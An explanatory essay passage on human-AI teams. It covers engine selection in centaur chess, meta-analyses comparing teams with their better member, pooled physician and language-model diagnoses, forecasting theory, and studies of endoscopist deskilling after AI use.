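About 30 of the published gain of 50 rating points therefore came from the first player, which was stronger than ordinary AlphaZero, and about 20 came from choosing among players. The other selection rules gained only 40 or 41 points, so their choices added about 10. The selector could also draw on 499 earlier runs from the same opening against the same opponent, which few people would have. It succeeded by using its players' records, much as the trained manager of Maia and Leela did, and did not have to evaluate any position itself.

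In *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers*, on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen describes a change in who does the supervising. He writes that the person in centaur chess mostly decided which program to follow when programs disagreed. Choosing between engines stopped making sense as they grew stronger and became useful again once they worked on different principles, but a program now makes the choice.

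The experiment by Zahavy and colleagues supports Cowen by showing that a program can choose among engines' moves. It doesn't show that a program chooses better than a person, because no person took part. Cowen also leaves out part of what centaur players did. ZackS directed the engines' searches as well as choosing among their moves, and Edwards set a goal for a hundred-move game. Zahavy and colleagues did not automate directing searches or setting goals.

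### The average result outside chess

There are few direct comparisons in chess between a human-AI team and its better member, but there are hundreds in other fields. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

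To compare such different tasks, they used *Hedges' g*, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation of the scores and corrects for small samples. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the team scored 2.3 points lower on average.

| Comparison with the better of person and AI | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All results | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
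| Tasks of choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Tasks of creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| People better than the AI alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The teams did much better than people alone (g = +0.64). The positive result for creating content comes from only 34 measurements and could be due to chance, although its difference from the result for choosing is statistically significant.

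The last two rows matter most as machines improve. Where the AI was stronger, teams scored 0.74 above people alone and 0.54 below the AI, so they closed a little more than half of the gap between people alone and the AI (0.74 / 1.28). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that whoever is better at a task is also better at judging when to trust the other. The person had the final say in more than 95 per cent of the systems.

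One research group's experiments used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In classifying birds, people alone scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 and the team 90. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 and the team 69. If AI comes to outperform people at more tasks, more of them should resemble the hotel reviews, unless people's role changes too. The same thing happened in the Maia and Leela simulations once Leela was a much stronger adviser than Maia.

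However, the average is a poor guide to any particular job, because almost 98 per cent of the variation between results reflected real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. The experiments covered tasks that researchers had chosen to study, which may differ from the ways people use AI at work. They also excluded tasks that neither people nor AI could do alone.

The method can also make teams look slightly worse than they are. Suppose a person, an AI and their team would all average 70 in the long run, but each measured score has a standard error of 3 points. The higher of the person's and the AI's measured scores will average about 71.7, so the team will appear, on average, about 1.7 points worse than its higher-scoring member. This bias shrinks when either the person or the AI is clearly stronger, so it probably explains little of the loss in the last row.

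In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, screen them and extract the data. They found 1,955 results in 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Teams again did better than people alone (g = +0.53) but worse than their better member alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). This loss is larger than in the earlier analysis, but the two intervals overlap, so it does not show that teamwork has deteriorated.

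Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI's own score, so the comparison with the better member uses less than a tenth of the data. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, and they warn that the agents may have missed studies or misread statistics.

The newer analysis also found a correlation across studies between better results and having people and AI handle separate parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments in which the researchers fixed such a division in advance. In the subtask experiment described earlier, the model did nearly all the parts, which shows that a nominal division of work may not hold in practice.

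### Pooling answers instead of choosing between them

In the experiments behind these averages, a person usually saw the machine's answer and then decided. A 2024 trial with 50 physicians is typical. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with access to a language model scored 76 per cent on written cases, and those without it scored 74 per cent. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

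Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined people and models in another way. They took 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had already made on 2,133 written cases and asked five language models about the same cases. The physicians never saw the models' answers. Each participant gave one or more possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, and a formula merged the lists:

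score of a diagnosis = sum over participants of (participant's weight / rank on that participant's list)

The researchers set the weights from past accuracy on a fifth of the cases and measured performance on the rest. They also counted different names or spellings of the same illness as one diagnosis.

In an invented example, a doctor and two models consider a patient who has a blood clot.

| | Weight | First choice | Second choice |
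|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 1.0 | Blood clot | Infection |
| Model A | 1.2 | Infection | Blood clot |
| Model B | 1.1 | Heart failure | Blood clot |

The clot scores 1.0 + 0.6 + 0.55 = 2.15, infection scores 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7, and heart failure scores 1.1. Pooling gives the right answer without anyone having to recognise that the doctor was right, even though each model carries more weight than the doctor and puts something else first.

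In the real data, pools that combined physicians and models did better than pools of only physicians or only models. Adding one physician improved every model, even though four of the five models beat the average physician. The models missed the right diagnosis altogether in 34 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and an individual physician had listed it in 30 to 38 per cent of those cases.

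Pooling keeps the physicians' answers independent, whereas Shi and colleagues' raters corrected fewer of the machine's errors when they had seen its list.

Pooling also works better on open-ended questions, because wrong answers are less likely to match than right ones. Suppose three independent sources are each right half the time, and the pooled answer is any that two of them share, or a random pick if all three differ. On a yes-or-no question, the majority is right half the time, no better than a single source. On an open-ended question where wrong answers almost never match, the pooled answer is right whenever at least two sources are (50 per cent of cases) and in a third of the cases where only one is (37.5 / 3 = 12.5 per cent), which raises accuracy to 62.5 per cent. Real sources are less independent than this, and Zöller and colleagues found that models shared wrong diagnoses with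 each other more often than with physicians.

The theory of combining forecasts explains why the weights matter as well. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a person who doesn't know how good an AI's predictions are. If the person's errors and the AI's errors tend to go in opposite directions, a cautious rule for using the AI is certain to help. If they tend to go in the same direction, such a rule exists only when

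γ < δ × (share of the variation in the person's estimate that is error).

Here δ is the lowest covariance the person considers possible between the AI's predictions and the truth, and γ is the highest covariance between the AI's errors and the person's. When δ is 0.4, γ must be below 0.2 for a person whose estimates are half error, and below 0.08 for a more accurate person whose estimates are one-fifth error.

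Byun and Wilder found that people and language models erred in the same direction on forecasting and social-science questions. Asking the models to focus on factors that others might miss reduced the overlap but didn't reliably remove it. However, if the person knows how the AI's predictions relate to the truth, almost any new information in them is useful. Testing on past cases with known answers, as Zöller and colleagues did to set their weights, provides some of that knowledge. The theorem compares the team with the person alone, so it doesn't guarantee that the team will beat a stronger AI.

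The gains in diagnosis may not last. Zöller and colleagues used models that are now old, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and a physician added least to the best of them. They also regard their gains as an upper limit for ordinary practice, because the editors who selected the cases probably left out many simple ones. A doctor who receives the pooled list still has to choose among the diagnoses on it.

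### Whether supervisors lose their skill

Pooling needs people who can still reach a good answer without the machine, and regular use of AI might weaken that ability. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied this in four Polish centres that had introduced a program that marks possible growths during bowel examinations. They looked only at examinations done without the program, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

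The 19 doctors were very experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, according to The Hospitalist. The outcome was the share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the figures:

| | Examinations without AI | With an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the program arrived | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
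| After it arrived | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |

The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) means that about 60 fewer patients had an adenoma detected in every 1,000 examinations. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

The study compared two periods without assigning doctors to use AI or not, so anything else that changed between them could have caused the fall in detection rates. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully. The researchers also reported a larger fall in centres that had started with higher detection rates. Chance alone would tend to produce this pattern, because a centre with an unusually good three months will usually do less well in the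 next three, but that wouldn't explain the overall fall.

A longer trial in Norway found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used a similar program. The percentages measure how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

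| | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had the program. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last periods. The doctors had gained more than a year's practice by the end, which could have hidden some loss of skill. The experienced doctors got no measurable help from the program, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill.

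Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish doctors were still using the program on some patients while working without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors who are used to a program marking growths may search less actively when it is off, but return to searching actively once they stop using it altogether. That would reconcile the two studies, but it would still be a concern for a hospital that uses AI every day and needs its doctors to notice what the program misses.

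A trial could test this by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without the program for a year, and having both groups examine some patients without it every month. Continuing the monthly examinations after the first group stops using the program would show whether any loss was temporary.
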